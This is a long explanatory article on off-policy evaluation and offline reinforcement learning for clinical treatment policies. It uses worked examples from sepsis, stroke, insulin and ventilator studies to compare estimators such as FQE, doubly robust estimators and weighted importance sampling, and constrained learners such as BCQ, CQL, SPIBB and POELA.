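Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or existing balance checks cannot assess decisions over such long periods. Either way, they argue, nobody can yet conclude that the studies are statistically robust. The limits of the check are certainly part of the explanation, because it weights patients by the same products of probabilities as importance sampling, so its effective sample size shrinks in the same way. The check remains practical for the first one or two decisions, but even then it cannot test balance on variables that nobody recorded.

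Grouping records into time windows can also reverse the order of events. When a patient's glucose rises and a nurse increases the insulin an hour later, both events may fall into the same 4-hour window. Researchers commonly match each window's treatment with the measurements from the window before, to avoid using information from after the decision. The rise in glucose then appears to follow the insulin that it prompted. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* examined insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV and found this reversal in more than 70% of the pairs in which a glucose measurement and an insulin change fell in the same window.

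The study then trained three algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes and ran the policies in the simulator. Policies that learned from records in 4-hour windows all did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than policies that learned from the unaltered records. Yet FQE on the windowed records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those the policies achieved. The simulator may exaggerate the loss in performance, because its decisions came at random intervals, while real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Of 50 healthcare studies that the researchers reviewed, 43 had put their records into regular intervals and only three had tested a policy prospectively in people.

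Reversed pairs became more common as the windows grew wider. The highest ESS among Sun and Tang's policies also rose with longer steps, so choosing the step size by ESS would select the records with the most distorted timing. The diabetes study avoided this problem by keeping the original decision times and using a form of reinforcement learning that allows for unequal intervals. Its two algorithms that went beyond imitation outperformed the simulated clinician, and FQE predicted their results fairly accurately.

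## Do other ways of estimating a policy's value escape the problem?

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicted the results of those diabetes policies without importance weights. Other estimators also avoid multiplying a long chain of probability ratios, or use the product only as a correction. In exchange, some rely on regression to estimate the outcomes of treatments that clinicians seldom gave, and nearly all need the recorded state to contain everything in a patient's past that matters for the future.

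### Joining one patient's stay to another's

The AI Clinician's developers learned their policy from a model of the disease, and a model of that kind can also estimate a policy's value. Write P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) for the share of patients given treatment *a* in state *s* who moved next to state *s*′, and r̂(*s*, *a*) for their average recorded reward. The estimated value of a state under the policy π then satisfies

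V̂(*s*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) [ r̂(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V̂(*s*′) ]

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 for the AI Clinician. Solving these equations for all states and averaging V̂ over the patients' first states gives the policy's estimated value.

With a model, every recorded decision that agrees with the policy contributes to the estimate, even if other decisions in that patient's stay disagree with it. Suppose 1,000 patients face 13 decisions each and clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time. On average, 0.12 patients match the policy throughout, so importance sampling has almost no data to use. The model has about 500 examples of the recommended treatment at each decision, and it combines the first hours of one patient's stay with the next hours of another's, and so on.

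This is valid only if two patients in the same state have the same prospects however they got there, which is called the *Markov property*. Suppose clinicians decide twice whether to give a drug, and give it half the time at each decision. Mortality is 10% after one dose or none and 50% after two, but the recorded state does not include earlier doses. Among patients who received the drug at the second decision, half had already had one dose, so 30% died. The model therefore estimates 30% mortality for a policy of always giving the drug. Importance sampling uses only the quarter of patients who received both doses and correctly estimates 50%.

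Gottesman and colleagues ask whether a state needs to include the last vasopressor dose, the cumulative dose, or a record of every dose. Including more history makes the Markov property more plausible, but it also splits patients into smaller groups, so each probability is estimated from fewer patients.

Small groups of patients can make a policy look better than it is, because the policy was chosen for its high estimates. If three patients in a state received an unusual dose and all survived, the model predicts certain survival, and a learning algorithm will favour that dose. This helps explain why the model-based estimates for sepsis were stable but far too high across the 50 splits of the records.

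### Repeating a regression

FQE estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward that a patient in state *s* can expect after treatment *a* if the policy makes every later decision. It begins with an arbitrary guess *Q*₀, often the output of a neural network with random weights, and improves it in rounds. In each round, every recorded decision gets a target

*y* = *r* + γ Σₐ′ π(*a*′ | *s*′) *Q*ₖ(*s*′, *a*′)

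which is the reward that followed plus the discounted current estimate for the next state, with the policy choosing the next treatment. A regression of *y* on state and treatment gives *Q*ₖ₊₁. In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, where a stay has up to 20 decisions, the first round fits the deaths and survivals at the last decision, the second carries them back one decision, and 20 rounds carry them back to the start of the longest stays. The policy's value is then the average of *Q* over the first states, with treatments drawn from the policy.

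If the states form a finite table and every needed entry contains data, FQE gives the same answer as the model estimated from counts. With a neural network, FQE also predicts values for combinations of state and treatment that never occurred. Its output doesn't show which predictions are based on patient data and which are extrapolated by the network, whereas importance sampling at least produces a small ESS when a policy is far from clinicians' practice.

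Extrapolation can also make the procedure unstable. The regression minimises its error on the treatments clinicians gave, but the next round's targets use its predictions for the policy's treatments. Most proofs that FQE works therefore assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that the regression can represent both the true *Q* and the targets computed from any other *Q* it might produce. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, note that representing the true *Q* is not enough by itself.

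For example, suppose the regression assumes that value equals *c* times a severity score, and that every recorded patient moves from a score of 1 to a score of 2. No patient ever earns a reward, so the correct value of *c* is 0. If *c* starts at 1, the target for a patient with a score of 1 is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and the regression raises *c* to 1.98. After ten rounds *c* exceeds 900. The error grows because each target depends on the estimated value at a score of 2, and the records don't show what happens to patients after they reach that score. If the records also included an equal number of patients whose stays ended at a score of 2, each round would cut *c* by about 60%.

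Some researchers skip FQE and report *direct* estimates, the *Q*-values that the learning algorithm computed for its own policy. These tend to be too high because the algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimate, which favours overestimated treatments. Suppose six treatments are equally good, with a true mortality of 20%, and 100 patients received each. On the ±100 scale, each estimate has a standard error of 8 around a true value of 60, and the highest of the six averages about 70, which corresponds to 15% mortality. The algorithm picks that treatment, assigns it a value of 70 and carries the error into its estimates for earlier decisions. FQE on new patients would give 60 on average, but FQE on the same patients would give the same 70.

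### Correcting the regression with weights

The doubly robust (DR) estimator applies the importance weight only to what the regression's prediction missed. For a single decision, a patient contributes

V̂(*s*) + [π(*a* | *s*) / *b*(*a* | *s*)] × (*R* − Q̂(*s*, *a*))

where V̂(*s*) is the average of Q̂ over the policy's treatments. Suppose the policy always gives treatment A, clinicians give it half the time, and 20% of patients who receive it die. If the regression correctly predicts 60, a survivor who received A contributes 60 + 2 × 40 = 140, a patient who received A and died contributes 60 − 2 × 160 = −260, and a patient who received something else contributes 60. The average is 60. If the regression wrongly predicts 90, the three contributions become 110, −290 and 90, and the average is still 60. The estimate is right on average if either the regression or the clinicians' probabilities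 are right, hence "doubly robust".

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator to sequences. Working backwards from the last decision, each step computes

DRₜ = V̂(*s*ₜ) + ρₜ (*r*ₜ + γ DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))

where ρₜ is the probability ratio for that decision. Because ρₜ multiplies everything that comes later, the error at the last decision still carries the product of all the ratios.

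A good regression reduces those errors, but an individual's survival is hard to predict. If a perfect model of risk explained a quarter of the variation in outcomes after a single decision, an evaluation with an ESS of 25 would become as precise as one with an ESS of 33.

When the regression and the estimated probabilities of clinicians' choices are both wrong, the error in the DR estimate depends on the product of their errors. If a ratio is 20% too high and the regression is 10 points too low, the estimate for one decision is only 2 points too high. Over 13 decisions, the error can grow much larger. If the behaviour model puts the probability of every clinician's choice 10% too low and the regression is again 10 points too low throughout, the DR estimate is about 29 points too high, equivalent to almost 15 percentage points of mortality.

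The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) divides the weights at each decision by their sum, as weighted importance sampling does. But WDR adds corrections to predictions instead of averaging recorded outcomes, so its estimate can fall outside the possible range. This is how Pei and colleagues could get a score for random doses that was worse than the score for certain death.

### Weighting states and treatments

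*Marginalised* importance sampling gives a weight to each recorded decision instead of each stay:

ω(*s*, *a*) = *d*π(*s*, *a*) / *d*_b(*s*, *a*)

Here *d*π is the share of all decisions under the learned policy that would be to give treatment *a* in state *s*, and *d*_b is the same share in the records. The average of ω × *r* over the recorded decisions, multiplied by the number of decisions per patient, estimates the policy's value using one ratio for each decision instead of the whole product.

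Nobody observes *d*π, so researchers have to infer it from the way patients move between states. With discounting, it must satisfy

*d*π(*s*′, *a*′) = π(*a*′ | *s*′) [ (1 − γ) *d*₀(*s*′) + γ Σ *d*π(*s*, *a*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ]

where *d*₀ is the distribution of first states and the sum runs over all states and treatments. The equation says that patients are in a state either because they started there or because the policy's earlier treatments led them there. Van der Laan and Kallus solve it by repeated fitting, much as FQE does for *Q*, but in a way that remains stable whenever the fitted family of functions can represent the true ω. Their method does not need the clinicians' probabilities, so it sidesteps the errors in the behaviour model that compound in ordinary weights.

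Marginalised weighting depends on the Markov property just as much. In the example of the two doses, it would also estimate 30% mortality instead of 50%. The weights can still be very large if the policy sends many patients into states that are rare in the records. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, another paper by van der Laan and Kallus, describes a practical difficulty. Researchers can check a regression for mortality against deaths among patients not used to fit it, but they have no recorded values of ω to check a fitted ω against, so they have little to guide their choice of settings.

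Where the records do not cover the policy, van der Laan and Kallus stop counting rewards at the first unsupported decision. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. In sepsis, however, the only reward arrives at the end, so the bound treats every patient with an unsupported decision as a death. Suppose survival earns 1 and death 0, the policy makes an unsupported decision for 30% of patients, and 85% of the others survive. Ignoring discounting, the bound is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.60. If clinicians save 80% of their patients, this bound can't show which policy is better.

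### What the best possible estimator could achieve

Jiang and Li also proved a limit that applies to every unbiased estimator, whatever its design. It covers problems in which the outcome comes at the end and may depend on the patient's entire history, so that no two different histories can share a state. For *n* patients with *H* decisions,

*n* × variance ≥ Σₜ E[ (ρ₁ × … × ρₜ₋₁)² × Var(*V*(*s*ₜ)) ]

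with *t* running from 1 to *H* + 1. *V*(*s*ₜ) is the patient's expected outcome under the policy given everything up to that point, and its variance measures how much the prognosis can shift between one decision and the next. Each shift counts in proportion to the squared product of the ratios so far. A DR estimator with a perfect *Q* reaches the limit, so no cleverer formula can improve on it without a further assumption.

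The bound also shows how much difference the assumption about the state makes. This example uses the 3,855 sepsis patients with 13 decisions each, 70% agreement at every decision and 20% mortality, and assumes that the uncertainty about each patient's survival resolves evenly over the stay. The Markov case uses a companion bound from the same paper, which replaces the product of ratios with the marginal ratio ω.

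| Estimator | Equivalent number of patients | Standard error in mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting whole stays, no outcome model | 37 | 6.5 points |
| Best unbiased estimator, outcome may depend on the whole history | 158 | 3.2 points |
| Best unbiased estimator, Markov property holds and patients pass through the same states as under clinicians | About 2,760 | 0.8 points |

A perfect outcome model quadruples the effective sample, and using the Markov property multiplies it by a further 17. The resulting 2,760 is a best case, because a policy that treats patients differently will usually lead them to different states. If the prognosis stayed uncertain until after the last decision, the effective sample with a perfect outcome model alone would fall back to 37.

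FQE and other biased estimators can have a variance below these limits. When they do, their narrow intervals for a policy that departs from clinicians' practice at every other decision come from the regression's assumptions and the Markov property, and data from more patients of the same kind cannot confirm either.

### Tests of the estimators

The most favourable evidence for FQE comes from Tang and Wiens (2021), who compared ways of choosing among candidate policies for treating sepsis. They used simulated patients, so they could measure each policy's true value by running it. According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.89 for FQE and below 0.3 for direct estimates, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A correct ranking helps a researcher choose among hundreds of candidates, but it doesn't show that any of them is better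 than clinicians. An estimator that overestimated every learned policy by 20 points would still rank them perfectly. Programmers also choose what a simulator's state includes, whereas intensive care records leave out things that influence both treatment and survival.

Estimators disagree when applied to real patient records. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations of sepsis policies using MIMIC-III, varying the estimator, the reward and the algorithm. The results changed substantially with the estimator and the reward, and in some cases policies that chose treatments at random scored higher than learned ones. Because the policies' true values are unknown, either the learned policies in those cases were worse than random treatment or the estimator ranked them incorrectly.

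Studies are hard to compare partly because researchers have used different estimators. Luo and colleagues list weighted importance sampling for the AI Clinician, versions of DR for several later sepsis policies, and direct methods for others. The name "direct method" is used for more than one quantity. Luo and colleagues' formula averages the *Q*-function of the *behaviour* policy over the learned policy's choices. Read literally, that is the value of letting the learned policy make one decision and clinicians make the rest, which departs much less from the data than following the learned policy throughout.

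Luo and colleagues also removed a state variable from the standard dataset that recorded the fluid given during the current four hours, since that fluid is part of the treatment. A behaviour model that can infer the treatment from the state inflates the ESS, as an overfitted model does. They also replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital, to bring the outcome closer to the decisions.

Some researchers now test policies on simulated patients built from physiology, in part because FQE is unreliable for policies far from the data. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks ventilator policies on *digital twins*, computer models of patients with respiratory failure. Such a model can simulate the effect of settings that no clinician chose, because its equations describe the lungs rather than how clinicians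 treat patients. But the accuracy of the simulation depends on those equations, and a policy tuned on the simulator will exploit its mistakes.

### A gain in stroke care that faded

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* used a Korean registry of stroke patients at 20 hospitals to evaluate policies that choose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Because the ESS was only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, the study ruled out importance sampling and relied on regression with FQE, which it called the least problematic method available.

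The main reward was based on the patient's disability three months after the stroke, scored on the modified Rankin scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The score was divided by 6 and made negative, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a near-complete recovery. One point on the scale is therefore worth 0.167, and the study takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

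FQE estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the clinicians', with a *p*-value of 0.048. With an added penalty for getting worse in the first 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101 and the *p*-value fell to 0.0002. Even if accurate, these gains are only 4% and 6% of a one-point change, which patients would notice. Over about 450 training runs, the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. A WDR estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from FQE's by 0.055, eight times the 0.0069 gain.

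The study then removed prognosis from the reward. A separate model used 743 variables recorded before treatment to predict each patient's disability, and explained 70% of the variation. The new reward was the difference between the actual and predicted scores, so a patient who did as well as predicted received a reward of zero. The gain fell to 0.0033 (*p* = 0.13), and to 0.0025 (*p* = 0.29) when the penalty for early deterioration was adjusted in the same way. For disability after one year, in 35,744 patients, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

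The study's explanation is "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, and that the original reward carried this pattern into the estimated value. But a prediction made before treatment cannot depend on the policy, so subtracting it from the reward lowers the value of the learned policy and of the clinicians by the same amount, the average prediction. An accurate evaluation of a fixed policy would therefore have given the same gain over the clinicians before and after the subtraction.

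The gain could fade anyway for two reasons. FQE may have adjusted badly for severity, even though severity was in the state, and so credited the policy for having healthier patients. Or the algorithm may have learned a different policy from the new reward, as the rise in ESS from 0.21% to 2.5% of the sample suggests. The new reward also dropped the penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that the estimates were fragile. Adjusting only the disability score turned the gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065, a change larger than any gain in the study.

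Analyses without reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. The apparent benefit of statins shrank by 75% after the same adjustment, and none of three treatment comparisons found a significant reduction in repeat strokes. The registry results suggest that the learned policy adds little to care that already follows guidelines closely, not that the drugs do nothing, since dual antiplatelet treatment was associated with slightly lower mortality. A small benefit from the policy remains possible, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.010 with the original reward, which is larger than the 0.0069 it first reported.

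There were only two decisions, and 98.3% of the state variables were the same at both, so a long horizon did not cause these problems. FQE had to carry outcomes back only one step, yet its estimate still depended on how researchers defined the reward.

The study's criticism of earlier work is less convincing. It criticises several highly cited papers for using direct estimates and suggests that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 would shrink to 0.001–0.003 under FQE. But its own checklist shows that the AI Clinician and a study of coronary artery disease used weighted importance sampling, and a second sepsis study used matching. The factors of 5 to 131 do not apply to either method.

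### Patients whose care happened to match

Another method avoids the weights by comparing patients according to how closely their treatment matched the policy's recommendations. It keeps every patient in the analysis, and the result is easy to explain to a clinician. The dose-difference curves that appeared to support the AI Clinician are comparisons of this type, but Gottesman and colleagues explained why similar curves also favour policies that treat patients at random or not at all.

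Most doses in intensive care are small, and a few are very large. The four non-zero dose levels each hold a quarter of the recorded doses, so the typical dose in all but the highest level is close to zero on the scale of the chart. Unless the policy recommends the highest level, the difference between the actual and recommended doses is therefore close to the actual dose. The chart then shows that patients on large doses die more often, whatever the policy. For vasopressors, the curves for the learned, random and no-treatment policies were indistinguishable. Dividing the doses into levels of equal width would not help much, because nearly all patients would fall into the lowest few.

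The study of VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, made a more careful comparison. The system's developers, at Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions, published their results in October 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the study in an essay for Nonalgorithmic, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The developers built the system on data from 3,002 patients and validated it on 283 from the Seoul hospital and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic. After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

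Differences of that size can arise even when the settings have no effect on outcomes. Suppose a policy always recommends gentle settings. Half of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and will have 20 ventilator-free days, and half are severely ill and will have 8, regardless of the settings. Clinicians use gentle settings for 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Patients whose care matched the policy then average 17.6 ventilator-free days and the others 10.4, a gap of 7.2 days. Weighting by severity closes this gap if the records capture severity fully. Bihorac is concerned that they may not, since a clinician may choose a setting because of a change that was poorly recorded, and clinicians and the policy may agree more often about patients who are easy to manage.

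Unlike off-policy evaluation, the comparison also does not estimate what would happen if a hospital followed the system throughout. A patient whose care resembled the recommendations more than average may still have received different treatment many times, and the gap in ventilator-free days includes such patients. VentPilot's developers also ran FQE, which estimated a higher value for the system than for clinicians. That estimate is in units of the study's reward and has the usual weaknesses of FQE. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation.

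Matching can also compare each patient with similar patients who received a different treatment. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) evaluated ventilator policies on MIMIC-III and found that a readable decision tree did about as well as deep reinforcement learning and better than imitating clinicians. Matching needs no product of ratios, but when few patients received the recommended treatment, the closest match may not be very similar. The shortage of data then leads to bias instead of variance.

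Agreement with clinicians is still worth measuring because it indicates how hard a policy will be to evaluate. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, the protocol for an international study, makes it the main outcome, measured as the share of time during which clinicians' ventilator settings fall within the system's recommended ranges. The system covers five settings, including the breathing rate and the share of oxygen. If clinicians matched each setting 90% of the time, independently across settings and decisions, they would match all five 59% of the time. Over 11 decisions, only about 3 patients in 1,000 would receive matching settings throughout.

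## How do learning algorithms keep a policy within the data?

How far a policy departs from clinicians' behaviour depends partly on the algorithm that learned it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, which is often one that few patients received. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that limit how far a policy can depart from the data.

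### A treatment that two patients received

Suppose clinicians gave treatment A to 500 patients in the same state, and 80% survived. They gave treatment B to two patients, and both survived. The estimated survival rate is 80% for A and 100% for B, so a *greedy* rule, which picks the treatment with the highest estimate, chooses B. But if B's true survival rate were 60%, both patients would still survive 36% of the time. When a state has many rarely used treatments, it is more likely that at least one of them will look perfect by chance.

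One correction is to ignore treatments with too few records. A minimum of 20 patients rules out B. Another is to subtract a margin that shrinks as records accumulate, which researchers call *pessimism*. If the margin is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of patients, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.65, so the rule chooses A. Both corrections can still fail. A treatment with 18 survivors among 20 patients would meet the minimum and score 0.79 after the subtraction, slightly higher than A. A treatment no better than A would do at least that well 21% of the time.

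A bad estimate also distorts earlier decisions. Suppose that four hours earlier, clinicians chose between two other treatments, each with hundreds of records. The first leads to the state above, and the second leads to a state where 90% of patients survive. The algorithm calculates the first treatment's value as if the patient will receive B next, so it assigns a value of 1.00 and selects that treatment. If B saves 60% of patients, the policy lowers survival from 90% to 60%, despite the hundreds of records for each earlier treatment. Each round of updating carries the error back by another decision.

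A neural network makes the problem worse because it also predicts values for treatments that no patient in a given state received, and taking the maximum selects the predictions that are too high. An algorithm learning a game would then try the overrated action, see the result and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm gets no new data to correct this *extrapolation error*.

### Four ways to limit the algorithm

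Q-learning fits *Q*(*s*, *a*) by repeated regression, as FQE does, but the target for each recorded decision uses the best next treatment instead of a fixed policy's choice:

*y* = *r* + γ maxₐ′ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

In the usual sepsis problem, the maximum is over all 25 treatments. Four families of algorithm, introduced between 2019 and 2021 and now often used as baselines, limit the resulting errors in different ways.

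*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) filters out treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Sun and Tang used a version that takes the maximum only over treatments whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy, *b̂*(*a*′ | *s*′), is at least a threshold ε. Another version divides that probability by the probability of the clinicians' most common treatment and compares the ratio with a threshold *f*. Setting *f* to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 leaves only the most common treatment. In the example, clinicians chose B 0.4% of the time, so any usual threshold removes it. But because the filter uses proportions rather than counts, a treatment can pass on very little data. If only five patients were in a state and one received B, B has an estimated probability of 20% and passes. The filter also depends on accurate probability estimates.

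*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps every treatment but lowers the values of rare ones. It minimises the average over recorded decisions of

½ (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*)² + α [ log Σₐ′ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The first term is the usual regression error. The bracket is large when treatments other than the recorded one have high values, and α sets how much that matters. In a single state with a separate estimate for each treatment, the minimum is at

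*Q*(*a*) = *q*(*a*) − α [ π_Q(*a*) / *b*(*a*) − 1 ]

where *q*(*a*) is the average recorded outcome and π_Q is a policy that gives each treatment a probability proportional to exp *Q*. The ratio π_Q/*b* is the one that appears in an importance weight. Averaged over π_Q's own choices, the penalty equals α times the chi-square divergence between π_Q and the clinicians, the same distance that determines the effective sample size for one decision.

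With α at only 0.01, B's estimate falls from 1.00 to about 0.15, while A's stays at 0.80. With α at 4, B's estimate is about −3.9, on a scale where 0 means certain death. Under a strong penalty, the values therefore no longer estimate survival, and as the penalty grows, the ranking of treatments depends more on how often clinicians chose them.

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never uses the value of an unrecorded treatment. It fits a state value *V*(*s*) to the *Q*-values of the recorded treatments only, weighting squared errors by τ where *Q* is above *V* and by 1 − τ where it is below. The regression target for *Q* is *r* + γ*V*(*s*′). At τ = 0.5, *V* is the average value of the treatments clinicians gave, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best recorded treatment. In the example, *V* is 0.801 at τ = 0.5, 0.807 at τ = 0.9 and 0.857 at τ = 0.99.

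A final step in IQL imitates the recorded treatments, weighting each by exp(β(*Q* − *V*)), where β sets how strongly the policy favours treatments with better estimates. With τ = 0.9 and β = 3, the policy gives B to 0.7% of patients instead of 0.4%. B's estimate is still 1.00, so a researcher who skipped this step and picked the treatment with the highest *Q* would choose B.

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB) follows the clinicians' policy where data are scarce. If fewer than *N*∧ patients in a state received a treatment, the learned policy gives it exactly as often as clinicians did. The rest of the probability goes to the best treatment with enough records. With *N*∧ = 20, the learned policy in the example is identical to the clinicians'. If another 100 patients had received a treatment with 85% survival, that treatment would get 99.7% of the probability and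 B would keep 0.3%. The learned policy is provably, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the clinicians', and a larger *N*∧ narrows this margin. The proof assumes countable states, such as the AI Clinician's 750 groups, and the Markov property.

None of these methods supplies information about treatments that clinicians avoided. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, pessimistic methods need more data when there is a greater mismatch between the records and the states that a target policy visits. If the mismatch is infinite, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions.

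The limits also apply to each decision separately, whereas the effective sample size (ESS) depends on the whole stay. Guaranteeing an ESS of 100 among 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each would require a filter that admits only treatments clinicians choose at least 76% of the time. Two treatments in the same state can't both pass that threshold, so the filter would leave only the most common treatment in some states and none in the rest. Real filters are much looser, so researchers have to check the ESS afterwards.

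### How a search can avoid patients who died

Other algorithms skip *Q* and adjust the policy directly to raise its WIS estimate. This avoids assuming the Markov property, but in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, Yao Liu, Yannis Flet-Berliac and Emma Brunskill describe a different way to overfit. A policy can raise its estimate by choosing treatments that patients with bad outcomes did not receive. Those patients then get zero weight, so their outcomes no longer count in the average.

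Their example can be put in medical terms. Half the patients are mildly ill, and for each of them one treatment gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The other half are severely ill, and for them half the treatments give −1 and the rest give −5. The best possible policy averages 0. Suppose a small dataset contains a single reward of 1. A policy that repeats that success and gives every other patient a treatment other than the one recorded has a WIS estimate of 1. Its true value is about −1.5, because an untried treatment gives −3 on average in severe illness and close to 0 in mild illness.

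The error comes from searching for the policy that maximises the weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate. For a policy fixed in advance, the estimate would be sound in a large sample. The search does not require the weights within any group of similar patients to average about 1, although they should, because a policy can change which treatments patients receive but not which patients arrive.

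The standard precautions do not solve this. A separate validation set contains the same kinds of patients, so a policy that avoids the severely ill in one set avoids them in the other. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive does not help, because it shifts every WIS estimate by the same amount. When the policy avoids only a small group, a variance penalty has little effect and the ESS barely changes. A doubly robust estimator has a similar weakness, because the search can favour patients who did better than the regression predicted.

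The algorithm POELA restricts the policy to *eligible* actions, which for a patient in state *s* are the treatments that clinicians gave to at least one recorded patient within a distance δ of *s*. It sets the probability of every other treatment to zero and rescales the rest. It maximises a WIS estimate, computed with capped weights, minus a multiple of the estimate's standard error. Filtering treatments by estimated probability instead can give very different results, because a model may assign a sizeable probability to a treatment that no nearby patient received.

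A theorem gives the method weak support. For one decision, the weights of the patients within δ of any recorded patient sum to at least 1 − δ*LK*, where *K* is the number of treatments and *L* limits how quickly the policy changes from one state to another. With 25 treatments, this bound is above zero only if δ*L* is below 0.04. The bound is also never more than 1, whereas the weights of 100 similar patients should total about 100. The search therefore can't give a group no weight at all, but it could still give the group very little.

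The experiments are more persuasive. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill used a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. They scored policies on a scale where random treatment gets 0 and the best policy that an algorithm found by trial and error gets 100. POELA scored 95.9, and its validation estimate was within about 1 point of that score. Two policy searches that did not restrict policies to eligible actions scored about 77, and their estimates were 16 points too high. BCQ scored 13.6 and a pessimistic form of Q-learning scored 19.6, and their estimates were 81 and 74 points too high.

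When the simulator was changed so that its state satisfied the Markov property, pessimistic Q-learning scored 100 and POELA 89.5. Which kind of limit works better therefore depends heavily on whether the recorded state is complete, and in intensive care it probably isn't.

They also applied the learners to MIMIC-III sepsis patients, and accepted only policies with an ESS of at least 200 on validation patients. The results on 2,995 test patients were:

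| Learner | Estimated value (95% interval) | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| POELA | 92.3 (90.9 to 95.8) | 437 |
| Policy search with a minimum estimated probability | 90.2 (87.2 to 93.3) | 298 |
| Policy search with a variance penalty only | 86.9 (83.5 to 89.7) | 289 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | 27.0 (13.4 to 42.5) | 218 |
| BCQ | 25.6 (7.9 to 41.9) | 207 |
| Clinicians | 81.1 (79.8 to 82.2) | 2,995 |

POELA had both the highest value and the highest ESS, although ESS usually falls as value rises. Among patients who began with severe organ failure, its policy agreed with clinicians more often than the other learned policies did, as expected if the other policies were avoiding those patients. The comparison favours the three policy searches because they maximise the same kind of estimate that the test uses. When a neural network modelled clinicians' behaviour, POELA's value fell to 86.4 and its interval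 (79.7 to 91.7) included the clinicians' value of 81.1.

### Limiting the states a patient reaches

A policy can choose a common treatment at every decision and still lead patients into states that are rare in the data. Suppose clinicians give a large volume of fluid to 20% of patients at each step, regardless of their earlier treatment. A filter would usually allow this treatment. But only 1 patient in 15,625 would receive it six times in a row, so a policy that always chose it would soon be treating patients who had received more fluid than almost anyone in the records.

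*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) limits states and treatments together. Its method, OGSRL, first estimates how densely the recorded data cover the possible pairs of state and treatment, and draws a boundary, the *guardian*, that excludes the sparsest regions. It then builds a patient simulator, which predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases. Finally, it searches for the policy with the highest reward in the simulator, subject to a limit on how often simulated patients cross the boundary. It also limits the time they spend with oxygen saturation below 92% or with low urine output.

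They used 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III. The policy chooses exact doses of fluid and vasopressor instead of one of 25 dose categories. They compared the method with CQL and with similar learners that lacked the guardian. The last column below is a rough calculation, not their result. It multiplies the roughly 3,785 test patients by the match rate to the power of 13. The sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used had an average of 13 decisions each.

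| Policy | Decisions matching clinicians | Simulated mortality | Patients matching throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.3% | – |
| CQL | 79% | 4.9% | About 170 |
| CQL with the guardian | 91% | 5.5% | About 1,100 |
| OGSRL without the guardian | Almost none | Undefined | 0 |
| OGSRL | 55% | 1.4% | About 2 |

The guardian matters for learning in a simulator. Without it, the policy's doses jumped from step to step far more than clinicians' doses do, and the simulated stays were too unstable to give a mortality estimate. Policies trained with plain CQL also took simulated patients into states outside the recorded data, although CQL's penalty discourages rare treatments.

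The 78% fall in mortality, from 6.3% to 1.4%, is much less convincing. Yan and colleagues reported neither WIS estimates nor an ESS, and the simulator that produced the mortality figures comes from the same kind of nearest-neighbour model that the policy learned to exploit. By the rough calculation, about two test patients received the policy's treatment throughout. A policy can therefore stay within the guardian at each step even though almost no patient in the records was treated according to it from beginning to end.

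The state also has only 13 variables, which do not include blood pressure or lactate. A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing and one whose pressure is normal can therefore have similar states, so a vasopressor dose that clinicians would give only to the first is treated as well supported for the second. The guardian cannot detect this because its only inputs are the state variables.

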